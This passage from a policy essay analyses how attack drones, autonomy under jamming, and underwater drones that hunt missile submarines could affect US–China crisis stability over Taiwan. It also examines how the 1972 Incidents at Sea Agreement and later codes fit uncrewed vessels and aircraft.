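China's military may also feel less political restraint about hitting American forces than the theory suggests. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Taming the Hegemon*, it already expects the United States to intervene. A planner who thinks American forces will fight anyway loses little by attacking them first, and so is more likely to do it. Drones on allied soil also discourage a strike, because attacking them could bring Japan or the Philippines into the war, and China's planners may be less sure that those countries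 would fight otherwise.

### Whether dispersal removes the target

The main reply is that cheap weapons don't have to be stored in depots. Suppose an island holds 600 attack drones, each Chinese missile has an 80 percent chance of destroying the site it is aimed at, and China fires two missiles at each site. Each site then has a 4 percent chance of surviving.

| How the drones are stored | Missiles needed | Drones destroyed on average | Drones destroyed per missile |
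| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 depots with 120 drones each | 10 | 576 | 58 |
| 200 trucks with 3 drones each, all located | 400 | 576 | 1.4 |
| 200 trucks with 3 drones each, half located | 200 | 288 | 1.4 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why storage matters. Ten missiles would nearly eliminate a force kept in depots, while China would need 400, two-fifths of its estimated medium-range missiles, to attack the same force on trucks, and would first have to find every truck. Chinese analysts seem to recognise the benefit of dispersal. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024) notes their view that spreading forces out could help American and allied units survive.

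Pettyjohn and Campbell apply the same logic to Taiwan. They expect China to open a war with thousands of air and missile strikes, which Taiwan could not stop, and they want Taiwan's small units to hide and survive until China's fleet sets out. A pickup truck with drones in the back looks like any other truck. Taiwan's drones would probably not cause this first strike, because China would want to destroy Taiwan's aircraft, radars and headquarters in any case. The danger of attracting a strike is greater for American stocks on allied islands, because China might otherwise leave those islands alone.

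Dispersal also has weaknesses. Missiles are an expensive way to attack trucks, but China could hunt them with its own cheap drones. Taiwan is close enough to the mainland for this, while Japan's islands are less exposed. The trucks also need ammunition, crews and orders, so a force spread over 200 sites may still depend on one port and a few command posts. The Chinese experts' interest in American supply lines suggests they are aware of this dependence.

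The timing of dispersal is a harder problem. In peacetime, armies usually keep explosives in guarded depots because local people don't want armed drones parked in their streets and commanders worry about theft, so they would disperse the drones when a crisis began. The Diplomat warns that Beijing could read this as preparation for an attack, so Taiwan's attempt to survive a first strike might encourage one. Soviet crews in Cuba similarly drove warheads to the launch sites at night.

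The owner could reduce the danger by routinely moving some of the drones, so that movement in a crisis looked less unusual, or by building more small storage sites in advance. Both measures cost money and need an ally's consent, and neither helps if a crisis starts before the work is finished.

### How jamming leads to autonomy

Chinese forces would probably begin an invasion by attacking satellites and networks and jamming navigation signals, before most of the missiles arrived. A remotely piloted drone then loses contact with its pilot. Troops have found several ways around this, and each gives the machine a different amount of control:

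- A pilot can steer through a wire that unrolls behind the drone. Jamming has no effect on the wire, but its length limits the range.
- A pilot can select a target on the screen and let the drone finish the attack if the link fails. Ukrainian companies make cheap versions of this, often called pixel lock. Since a person chose the target, the American directive would treat the drone as semi-autonomous.
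- The owner can send the weapon into a defined area, or kill box, to attack what its own sensors find there. This makes it an autonomous weapon.

Distance largely decides which of these is possible. In the last 5 km, Taiwanese soldiers can see the landing craft and choose among them. At 80 km they can't see the ships, and Pettyjohn and Campbell do not expect Taiwan to have working links for tracking them individually, so they accept that weapons in the outer layer would attack any ship they met. The least supervised weapons would therefore operate farthest from Taiwan, where the fighting would start.

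A commander has to order the use of autonomy while the radio link still works. One who expects jamming within the hour must decide early, probably with poor information about what the other side is doing.

Autonomy can also reduce the pressure to attack first. Suppose a force of remotely piloted drones is worth 100 to its owner while the links work and 20 after jamming starts, so the owner gains 80 by launching early. If autonomy raises the value after jamming to 70, that gain falls to 30. These figures are invented too, but they show why an owner whose weapons still work without a link has less to lose by waiting, as long as the weapons survive the first missiles.

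China faces a similar choice, because its drones would also need communication links over the strait and defenders would try to jam them. Better jamming by each side gives the other a reason to rely on software. The Belfer Center describes this process in Ukraine, where jamming and false navigation signals made drones less effective from late summer 2024. It expects counter-drone defences to limit semi-autonomous weapons and make full autonomy more urgent. Chinese experts who recommend more electronic warfare against the hellscape may therefore encourage the United States to build the weapons that are hardest to recall.

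### Autonomous weapons in a blockade

The Belfer Center thinks China is more likely to start with a blockade than an invasion. The Chinese coast guard would board merchant ships and call the boardings customs inspections, while fishing boats from China's maritime militia crowded the area and warships waited nearby. Beijing could tighten or relax the pressure and would try to avoid open fighting.

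The Belfer Center judges that Washington would probably not use fully autonomous weapons in this case. The weapons would offer no clear advantage over crewed ships and remotely piloted drones for watching the blockade or escorting merchant ships, and programmers would struggle to write rules that were neither too aggressive nor too passive. Leaders trying to avoid a war would also want to decide for themselves whether China had crossed a red line. The president would almost certainly have the final say on using such weapons.

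The Belfer Center also considers using uncrewed forces as a tripwire, for example by programming them to fire on Chinese vessels that enter Taiwan's territorial waters. China would have no way to check that American commanders had given the software this authority. If it suspected a bluff, it could test the limit gradually. Like Schelling's box with the roulette wheel, the tripwire works only if the rival believes that its owner cannot switch it off.

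These reasons are persuasive, and the mix of ships in each scenario strengthens them. During an invasion, most merchant ships would avoid the strait, so a weapon that attacked any ship near the fleet would mostly find military targets. During a blockade, it would meet tankers, coast guard cutters and fishing boats, some of them working for the Chinese military.

Washington could probably use simple autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan much sooner than fully autonomous ones, which the study puts at least five years away. That estimate dates from early 2025, before much of the recent progress in AI, and covers weapons that could interpret the intentions of others and adapt as a battle changed. A boat that rams any ship in a kill box needs far less capability, and Pettyjohn and Campbell stress that weapons in the outer layer need not be very intelligent. Washington's restraint would therefore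 depend on its leaders' choices.

Jamming could also test that restraint. The Belfer Center expects China to use electronic warfare throughout a blockade, which could cut the links to remotely piloted drones before anyone fires a shot. Washington would then have to send crewed ships and aircraft, accept seeing less, or let its drones operate autonomously. The Belfer Center accepts autonomy for gathering intelligence and for some advanced mines. A surveillance drone that flies its route without a link poses little danger unless someone mistakes it for an attack drone, but a mine that chooses which ship to destroy is much closer to the tripwire that China might test.

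The prediction also covers only the United States. The available evidence does not show how much authority Chinese commanders would give their own machines.

### Whether autonomy favours attack or defence

The argument that uncrewed weapons favour defence is strongest for the crossing of the Taiwan Strait. An invader has to bring large ships through a narrow area on a schedule, while the defender can fire from hidden positions using weapons that cost a tiny fraction of what the ships do. Ukraine sank Russian warships with drone boats and held off a much larger army with cheap drones.

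Differences between war at sea and war on land weaken the comparison. Disabling a ship takes a larger warhead, and distances are longer, so cheap weapons lose part of their price advantage. The Diplomat notes that Ukraine often combined its drone boats with cruise missiles, and that missiles sank the *Moskva*, Russia's Black Sea flagship. In Pettyjohn and Campbell's own estimate, adding 50 missiles to 100 drones also raised the number of damaged ships from two or three to about ten.

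China could also build more autonomous weapons. The Belfer Center expects China's factories to give it an advantage in a race for them and thinks American purchases may help start that race. China could use the same cheap drones to search for hidden launchers, which would weaken concealment, the defender's best protection.

Autonomy may also help the side that attacks first more than the defender. Software finds a parked aircraft or a moored ship much more easily than a ship manoeuvring among decoys. A swarm programmed with known positions could hit ports, airfields and depots without a radio link, and would do the most damage before the other side had moved its forces. The Belfer Center suggests that in the far future a state that used autonomous weapons aggressively at the start of a war might gain a decisive advantage, but it doubts that they will change the balance soon.

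Jervis separated the cost of defence from the advantage of striking first, and around Taiwan cheap drones may reduce the former while increasing the latter. They could increase an invader's losses, making invasion less attractive to a government deciding calmly whether to start one. Once a crisis has begun, the same drones could make waiting more dangerous if they sit in depots within missile range or can reach the enemy's fleet at its piers. Their storage and range would then affect crisis stability more than their number.

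## Underwater drones and nuclear missile submarines

Drones that can sink ships in the Taiwan Strait threaten an invasion fleet, but drones that can find submarines could also threaten the nuclear weapons China would use to retaliate for an attack on its territory. A government that expects to lose its ability to retaliate has more reason to fear waiting than one that expects to lose some ships.

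### Where the missile submarines patrol

A second-strike force has to survive an attack and still retaliate. Missile silos are fixed and visible to satellites, but a nuclear-powered submarine can stay hidden under water for months. In the 1980s, American submarines gave Soviet leaders a strong reason not to strike first, however much those leaders feared the Pershing II. The United States keeps about 70 percent of its deployed long-range nuclear warheads on submarines, according to Erästö, Su and Wan's *Navigating Security Dilemmas in Indo-Pacific Waters* (2024), published by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

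Tom Stefanick, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, describes three rather different fleets in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). The table combines his account with SIPRI's figures for 2024:

| | Missile submarines | Probable patrol areas | Main protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 14 | Open Atlantic and Pacific | Quietness and tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean |
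| Russia | About 11, five of them in the Pacific | Barents and Kara seas, Sea of Okhotsk, waters off Kamchatka | Aircraft, ships, attack submarines and coastal defences |
| China | 6 | South China Sea and Yellow Sea, perhaps parts of the East China Sea and Bohai Gulf | Aircraft, ships, attack submarines and coastal defences |

Russia and China keep their missile submarines in protected waters near their coasts, which analysts call bastions, because the submarines have been noisier than American ones and their ports lie near American allies. China's missile submarines are based on Hainan, an island in the South China Sea, and to reach the open Pacific they must pass through narrow straits that the United States and its allies watch.

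### How a hunt for ordinary submarines could look

In a war over Taiwan, the US Navy would have a conventional reason to hunt Chinese attack submarines, which could sink ships carrying supplies to the island. SIPRI counted 69 of them in 2024, the largest such fleet in the world. But China probably also uses them to escort its missile submarines, so a search for one kind would cover much the same water as a search for the other. Bowers (2022), in *Counterforce Dilemmas and the Risk of Nuclear War in East Asia*, adds that a navy could attack a missile submarine by accident during a conventional war.

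Suppose China's navy finds a dozen American underwater drones off Hainan and then loses contact with two attack submarines. The United States may only have wanted to protect a convoy, but an attempt to destroy China's nuclear forces could begin the same way. A submarine on patrol rarely transmits, so Chinese commanders could not quickly confirm that their missile submarines were safe. Even survey work can arouse suspicion, because readings like those taken by the glider China seized in 2016 help a navy predict how sound travels under water.

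American statements give China some reason to suspect that the United States would threaten its missile submarines in a war. In its Maritime Strategy of 1986, the US Navy openly planned to threaten Soviet missile submarines in their bastions throughout a war. In 2018 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that China's missile submarines would be a capability that "must be countered". He could have meant missile defence, and Stefanick notes that recent public strategy has not emphasised attacks on missile submarines.

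China already reacts strongly to American and allied submarine hunters. Erästö and colleagues at SIPRI count 28 dangerous military encounters in the region from 2010 to early 2024, a quarter of which involved anti-submarine aircraft or helicopters. In 2022 a Chinese fighter released strips of metal foil that entered the engine of an Australian P-8, a patrol plane built to find submarines. The researchers think concern about submarines drives at least some of these incidents. The count alone is not enough to establish this, because patrol planes also fly missions unrelated to submarines near waters that China claims.

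Bowers finds that naval clashes rarely lead to sustained escalation. He is fairly optimistic about clashes between China and the United States because neither can invade the other, warships are expensive to lose, and it takes time to work out who sank a submarine. A threat to missile submarines is a likely exception, since it would give a clash at sea much higher stakes than usual. Drones also weaken the argument about expensive warships, because a navy can accept losing them.

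### How long a search would take

A rough calculation shows why underwater drones might worry a government with only six missile submarines. If each drone moves at 3 knots (5.6 km an hour) and detects any submarine within 2 km on either side, it travels 133 km and searches about 530 square kilometres a day. A hundred drones could then sweep a patrol area of 300,000 square kilometres in about six days.

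This assumes that the drones never cover the same water twice and that the submarine stays still. A moving submarine can move into water the drones have already searched. If the search is random, the chance of finding it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/T), where T is the number of days one full sweep takes. The chance is 63 percent after T days and 95 percent after 3T, and it takes more than 4T to reach 99 percent.

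The answer also depends on detection range and battery life. American law defines a long-range underwater drone as one that can travel more than 1,000 nautical miles. At 3 knots, a drone with a range of 1,000 nautical miles can travel for 14 days. If it starts 500 km away and has to return, it spends seven and a half of those days in transit, so only about 46 of the 100 drones are searching at any time.

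| Detection range | Drones searching | Days for one sweep | Days for a 95% chance of finding one submarine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 km | 100 | 6 | 17 |
| 2 km | 46 | 12 | 37 |
| 500 m | 100 | 22 | 67 |
| 500 m | 46 | 49 | 146 |

A detection range of 500 metres may be an overestimate. Drones mostly rely on passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, and shallow water full of ships is noisy. Submarines have also become very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

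The calculation ignores the submarine's own movement, which favours the submarine. At 5 knots it would also run into searchers, cutting the 17 days in the top row to about nine. Its captain could slow down, however, which would also make it quieter.

### After the first contact

Finding a submarine once is not enough to destroy it, especially if the attacker needs to destroy all of an enemy's missile submarines at about the same time. If a submarine passed right beside a drone at 5 knots and the drone followed at 3 knots, the submarine would be out of the drone's 2 km detection range in about half an hour. A drone that sped up to keep pace would soon drain its battery. Stefanick therefore thinks underwater drones are unlikely to trail missile submarines reliably for the next decade or two.

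The drone could instead call for a faster pursuer, but radio barely penetrates seawater and a sound signal might reveal the drone. If it waited six hours before surfacing to report, the submarine could be anywhere within 56 km, an area of nearly 10,000 square kilometres. After a day, that area would be about half the original search zone.

Many of the reports would also be wrong. Suppose the software on each drone checks once a minute for the sound of a submarine, and mistakes noise for a submarine once in 10,000 checks. A hundred drones would send about 14 false alarms a day, or 80 in one sweep, compared with perhaps a handful of real contacts. Less sensitive software would send fewer false alarms but miss more submarines.

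Drones that wait outside a submarine's home port avoid most of the search for it. American submarines often followed Soviet ones from their bases during the Cold War, and China's reliance on Hainan as a base for its missile submarines makes the tactic attractive. But the drones would be operating where the defender has the most aircraft, ships and seabed sensors. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its pursuer past those sensors.

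Stefanick treats the contest as two simultaneous searches, with each side looking for the other's submarine. Suppose an American attack submarine would need 20 days on average to find a Chinese missile submarine, while Chinese sensors would need five days on average to find the American one. The chance that China finds the American submarine first is 1/5 divided by the sum of 1/5 and 1/20, or 80 percent. If China doubles its sensors and so halves its search time, the chance rises to 89 percent. Underwater drones can carry some of those sensors, so the same type of drone can protect its owner's missile submarines near home and threaten a rival's near the rival's coast.

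### The Aquatic Tiger wargame

In November 2025 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran what it called the first wargame with public results on long-range underwater drones around Taiwan. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) reports that former American officials, scholars and industry experts played for two days, split into American and Chinese teams and a control team that judged the results. The AI-controlled drones could travel more than 1,000 km and carry sensors, mine-clearing equipment or a warhead. Such drones are still in development, so the organisers had to assume what they could do. Albacore, a company that develops them, funded the project and gave technical advice but did not help write the brief.

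1. In the first turn, China ordered cargo bound for Taiwan to pass through mainland ports for inspection. The United States sent underwater drones to watch, but other equipment took more persuasive pictures, and China did not change its plans.
2. In the second turn, a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard vessel. The frigate then exploded, apparently hit by a torpedo or an underwater drone. The Chinese team assumed that the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and attacked bases on Taiwan.
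3. In the third turn, the two powers fought over access to the island. Swarms of American drones sank Chinese ships in the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. In the Taiwan Strait, China destroyed drones faster than replacements could arrive.

The fighting was still escalating when the game ended. The drones did badly in the Taiwan Strait because it is shallow and they could enter only from its two ends. China could sweep the approaches with fishing gear or minesweeping equipment, string up nets, or hunt the drones with other drones. The drones were also slow, and swells of one to two metres often block most of the view from a camera mast about a metre high. The brief suggests that Taiwan launch underwater drones from its west coast, which would avoid the entrances.

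Players disagreed about how useful the drones were. The leader of the Chinese team thought that drones waiting off Chinese ports could help distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. The American team's leader found that the drones gave little strategic warning and that aircraft and satellites were better at this. The control team doubted that a single small warhead could do much damage to a large ship. The American leader thought afterwards that this judgment undervalued large numbers of drones used as a moving minefield.

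The brief lists the drones' unclear origin as an advantage because it should limit escalation, but in the second turn the Chinese team blamed the United States for the frigate without proof. A government might be able to deny that a drone is its own if the drone only watches, but probably not if it sinks a warship. The players also did not work out who would authorise each attack by a drone that was out of contact.

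During the third turn, China warned that it had deployed parts of its nuclear forces. Meanwhile, the American team wanted to weaken China's control of the South China Sea, where Chinese missile submarines patrol. The brief does not discuss the danger of these two things happening at once. One game with assumed weapons is weak evidence about how a war would go, but it shows how easily conventional planners can overlook nuclear risks.

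### Whether the oceans will stay opaque

Some analysts expect submarines to become harder to hide. Baker (2024), in *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, argues that American officials must prepare for a time when sensors everywhere make even their own missile submarines vulnerable. An article in the UK Defence Journal predicts that by the 2030s sensors may make the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies. AI would combine signals from many ships, aircraft and drones to locate submarines in real time. *Transparent Oceans?*, a 2020 Australian National University study, looked ahead to the 2050s and warned that keeping submarines hidden might become impossible.

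A network like this avoids several problems in the search estimate. No single drone has to chase a submarine if the next sensor can pick it up. Uncrewed surface vessels can use radio and carry more fuel than underwater drones. *Fishing Trawler Adapted Into Arctic Hunter Drone Ship* (Newdick, 2026) describes a planned British vessel that would listen for Russian submarines for 60 days at a time.

Underwater drones that track missile submarines would work best before a war. Once fighting began, Russia or China could sink the drones near a bastion, cut seabed cables and jam the links between sensors. A country that had located a rival's submarines in peacetime would therefore expect to lose track of them soon after fighting started, which would give it a reason to attack the submarines early.

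Other researchers think the oceans will remain opaque enough for missile submarines to stay hidden and retaliate. Stefanick expects new sensors to help defenders sooner than attackers, because they are easier to install and maintain near home than across an ocean. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examines quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar improves detection, and only gradually. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

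Progress with the vehicles has been slow. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Orca, the US Navy's very large underwater drone, is about five years late and that another American design, the Manta Ray, may need a decade to enter service. These delays reflect problems in American shipbuilding more than physical limits, and China may move faster.

The argument that the ocean will stay opaque is stronger over the next decade or so, because it addresses each step between hearing a submarine and destroying it. Forecasts about software deserve less trust. Horowitz's own article cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected algorithms to take about 45 years to do mathematical research, and they already do it. Better software could pick out fainter sounds, but it would not make a small battery last for months or let radio waves travel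 far through seawater.

Sanchez concludes that the new technologies pose no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are survivable today, but it is less certain that China's are. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that China's submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be sure of finding them once a crisis began. That doubt would deter an American president who needed certainty, but it might not reassure a Chinese leader who has only six submarines.

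### Why confidence matters

Horowitz argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that AI's effect on stability depends on how confident nuclear powers are in their second-strike forces. A government that expects its submarines to survive an attack has little reason to hand urgent nuclear decisions to software it does not fully trust, but one that doubts they would survive may value speed more than reliability. It might then automate its warning system, let local commanders launch, or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

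He suggests that Russia's interest in such vehicles, including Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo with no crew, may come from its conventional weakness. He thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan could be more tempted by automation than the United States, which has more confidence in its forces.

By this argument, underwater drones could make a crisis more dangerous even if they never found a missile submarine. If China believed they could find one, it might, like Schelling's frightened government, act on weaker evidence of an attack.

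Horowitz acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test his argument. He also expects other motives to matter. An authoritarian leader might automate nuclear forces because he distrusts his own officers, however safe his submarines were. Instead of automating, a government worried about its submarines can build quieter ones, put more sensors in its bastions or add missiles on land. Bowers thinks China's recent nuclear build-up is partly a response to conventional weapons that can threaten its nuclear forces, which suggests that fear may lead to more weapons before it leads to more automation.

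The United States could try to reduce China's fear by keeping its underwater drones away from Hainan. David Logan has recommended considering limits on operations against Chinese missile submarines, even though the United States would give up some conventional advantage. Keeping the drones away would also give China's attack submarines a safer route out of port. China would struggle to confirm that the drones had left, since they are designed to be hard to find.

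## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and rules for uncrewed vessels and aircraft

A promise to keep underwater drones away from Hainan would be hard to check. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union avoided that difficulty by regulating how ships and aircraft behaved when they met, which crews on both sides could see. It did not limit the size or weapons of either navy. People who propose rules for uncrewed weapons often start from this agreement, but its negotiators were thinking of ships and aircraft with crews.

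### Collisions and harassment in the 1960s

American and Soviet crews harassed each other for much of the 1960s. Pilots flew low over the other side's warships, and captains "shouldered" (deliberately bumped) rival ships. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making repeated close passes by the carrier USS Essex, killing its whole crew. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS Walker, which was trying to keep them from disrupting a carrier's flights. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes nearly a decade of such encounters. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* links them to the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis and to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together.

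The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs then needed only two nine-day sessions, held away from political attention. U.S. Secretary of the Navy John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's visit.

The main dispute was over how close ships and aircraft could come to each other. Soviet negotiators wanted the agreement to set minimum distances, while the US Navy preferred general standards of conduct. The Soviet side gave way on the understanding that the two could return to the question, but they never settled it.

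The text, which Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, sets beside later agreements, contains these main rules:

- Ships stay well clear of each other, and a ship that is watching the other side keeps far enough away not to endanger or embarrass the vessel it is watching.
- Ships do not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side. They do not launch objects towards its ships or light up their bridges.
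- Aircraft commanders use "the greatest caution and prudence" when they approach. They do not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
- Ships do not hinder the other side's formations, or vessels that are launching aircraft or taking on supplies.
- Ships in sight of each other use agreed international signals to show what they are doing, including when they are exercising with submerged submarines.
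- Each side gives notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft.

The agreement also gave the navies their own channel for reporting incidents. After a collision, the US Navy would send information through the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet navy through the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations would meet every year to go over complaints. The first review, in 1973, led to a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to merchant ships.

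### What happened to the number of incidents

Pedrozo reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. The drop is too large to be chance, but the agreement was not the only change. American forces were leaving Vietnam, which had been one cause of the crowding, and relations between the two governments had improved. The negotiations also followed an especially bad period, so some decline was likely anyway.

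The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 is a better test, because tension rose sharply while the rules stayed the same. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and Pedrozo found no serious incident between them. This is only one case, but it suggests naval rules can hold when two great powers are close to confrontation.

Some violations continued in the 1980s:

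- **Barents Sea, 1980.** The landing ship USS Harlan County was observing Soviet anti-submarine exercises, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The United States counted eight violations by Soviet ships and aircraft between 11 and 26 April.
- **Sea of Japan, 1983.** After shooting down the Korean airliner, Soviet forces interfered with American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage.
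- **Black Sea, 1988.** Soviet warships bumped two American ships that were sailing through Soviet territorial waters to assert a right of passage.

The response to the Harlan County incidents shows how the annual reviews worked. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), a Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might then say the agreement had lapsed, and that the review existed to deal with violations. The Americans attended but declined the more lavish entertainment, and their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

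In 1983 the United States protested through the agreed channel and the interference stopped. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, recalled that he told the Soviets to "cut it out" and "they did". The 1988 dispute was harder to handle this way because the agreement covers the high seas, and the collision happened in waters where the two governments disagreed about the right of passage. They settled that disagreement separately, with a joint interpretation of the law.

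John Lehman, Secretary of the Navy in the 1980s, said in 1983 that patterns of Soviet harassment stopped after Americans raised them at a review. The US Navy had also changed its procedures after Soviet officers complained about how American fighters closed in on their bombers. The Federation of American Scientists quotes Lehman as saying in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman had reason to praise a naval agreement, but he was building up the fleet against the Soviet Union and had no obvious interest in flattering its navy.

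### Why the two navies kept to it

The delegates were sailors who knew the risks of close manoeuvres at first hand. Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the Americans in 1973, told his team not to brag, pry for secrets or assume that the Russians were wrong. Winkler (2016) recounts in *Trust Began with a Lie* that the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage on the way. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel falsely told him that the Americans were still searching it. Alekseyev praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit.

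The Soviet navy also valued the agreement for the prestige it brought. The army dominated the Soviet armed forces, but the annual reviews gave the navy a relationship with its American counterpart that no other Soviet service had, so its officers had a reason to keep the reviews going.

Following the rules required little sacrifice, because neither side had to give up a ship or a weapon. Each could also retaliate for a violation the next time its ships met the other side's. Suppose a navy gains 2, in intelligence or prestige, from harassing a rival ship and loses 5 from being harassed. If both refrain, neither gains or loses, and if both harass, each loses 3. A navy that breaks the truce gains 2 today and then loses 3 in every later encounter. It does better to refrain if it values each encounter at least 40 percent (2 divided by 5) as highly as the one before.

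Uncrewed craft weaken this reasoning, because a navy suffers less when someone harasses a machine. If the harm from being harassed falls from 5 to 3, the required figure rises from 40 to 67 percent. A crisis also makes officers care less about next year's encounters, so compliance is hardest to sustain when it is most needed. The numbers are invented. The model also assumes each navy knows who broke the rules, which is less certain with small drones that many countries can buy.

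### The American and Chinese rules

The United States and China have no equivalent of the 1972 agreement, but they have several weaker arrangements. A 1998 agreement set up regular consultations on maritime safety. In April 2014, naval leaders meeting in Qingdao, China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, or CUES (U.S. Pacific Fleet, *Navy Leaders Agree to Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea*, 2014). It covers safe speeds and distances, the wording of radio messages and what to do when a ship is disabled. Later that year the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on encounters between their ships and aircraft, and in 2015 added a supplement on encounters in the air.

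Marine Link described these rules in 2015 as mostly non-binding, with exceptions and differing interpretations. In 2018 a Chinese warship nearly collided with an American destroyer in the South China Sea, and in 2023 another passed close to one in the Taiwan Strait. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) treats such approaches as breaches of international collision rules that the memorandum should have prevented. These incidents do not prove that the rules are useless, since there might have been more without them.

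Pedrozo, who helped the Pentagon negotiate the 1998 agreement, argued in 2012 against copying the 1972 agreement with China. Two of his reasons remain strong:

- Washington and Moscow both wanted their fleets to sail freely everywhere outside territorial waters, while China objects to foreign military surveys and surveillance up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.
- Most Chinese harassment came from coastguard-type agencies and civilian vessels. In 2009 two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the cable of an American surveillance ship, USNS Impeccable, and then stopped in its path. A navy-to-navy agreement would not have covered them.

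His argument that China's navy was too weak to deserve equal treatment is less convincing now that the navy has more than 140 major surface warships. He also objected that an agreement would raise the Chinese navy's prestige at home, but prestige was one reason the Soviet navy protected the 1972 agreement.

China may also be less eager to avoid risk than the Soviet Union was. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, American officials decided that bad relations were a reason to hold the agreement's review. Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that Beijing, by contrast, tends to treat military talks as a reward for good behaviour and deliberately raises the sense of danger to discourage American operations near China. If he is right, China gains something from close calls that the Soviet navy, at least by 1972, had decided was not worth the risk.

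### Clauses that assume a crew

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, examined how the existing texts apply to uncrewed craft. The table draws mainly on his findings.

| Rule | What it assumes | Problem for uncrewed craft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of a warship in CUES and the 2014 memorandum | An officer commands the ship and a disciplined crew mans it | The rules seem to exclude uncrewed warships |
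| Lookout, in the collision regulations | Somebody keeps watch at all times | Nobody is aboard, and the rules do not settle whether cameras and software are enough |
| Radio calls | Someone hears the call on the usual frequency and replies | The craft may not have the equipment, or anyone listening |
| Ban on shining lights at a bridge or lasers at personnel | The danger is to people | Nothing forbids blinding a camera or jamming a control link |
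| Ban on boarding or salvaging military craft without consent | The object counts as a military vessel or aircraft | If it does not, the owner's protection is in doubt |
| Collision avoidance in the air, 2015 | Pilots in both aircraft | The wording is ambiguous, with little guidance for two drones that meet |
| Limits on close approaches by aircraft, 1972 | The aircraft has a crew | A drone has no protection |

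The definition of a warship causes several of these problems. It appears in the law of the sea and, in much the same words, in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022). Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* notes that the 2014 memorandum takes its definition of a military vessel from the law of the sea and CUES. The collision regulations use the broader term "vessel", which, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, covers any watercraft "capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". An uncrewed boat may therefore have to follow the collision regulations without having the protections of a warship.

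China seized an uncrewed American underwater glider in 2016, two years after it signed the memorandum. A clear rule against taking uncrewed craft would have given Washington a stronger complaint, though the Chinese sailors might have taken the glider anyway.

The rules are least helpful when a drone loses its link. A crewed ship that cannot steer shows two red lights, and other captains know to keep away. An uncrewed boat that has lost its link may still be steering along its last programmed route, but there is no standard signal to warn other crews that nobody can change its course. It is also unclear whom a rival captain should call, or whether the remote operator takes on the duties of a ship's master. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization planned voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and mandatory rules for 2028.

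General standards of conduct are harder to apply to software than to people. A pilot can interpret "caution and prudence" as the situation requires, but a programmer has to turn the phrase into metres and seconds. Two governments will probably choose different figures, so one side's software may classify the other's careful approach as an attack. This strengthens the old Soviet case for fixed distances, although a published distance also shows a rival how close it can safely come.

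A destroyer can pass another ship with its guns pointing away, but a one-way attack drone is itself the weapon, so it is aimed at whatever lies ahead of it. For these drones, a rule against aiming weapons would have to govern course and speed.

Moscow and Washington closed some of these gaps in the 1989 *Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities*, which defines aircraft as any military aircraft, with or without a crew. It also restricts harmful interference with the other side's command networks and requires a state that learns it is causing such interference to stop. But China is not a party, and other clauses assume a crew. For example, forces that stray over a border have to follow instructions to leave or go to a designated place. A drone flying a fixed route, as the Russian drones over Poland probably were, cannot follow such instructions.

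### The Reaper over the Black Sea

The United States lost an MQ-9 Reaper in March 2023 in an encounter with Russian aircraft. Shugart judges that the Russian pilots' conduct, which included flying in front of the drone, would have violated the 1972 agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew.

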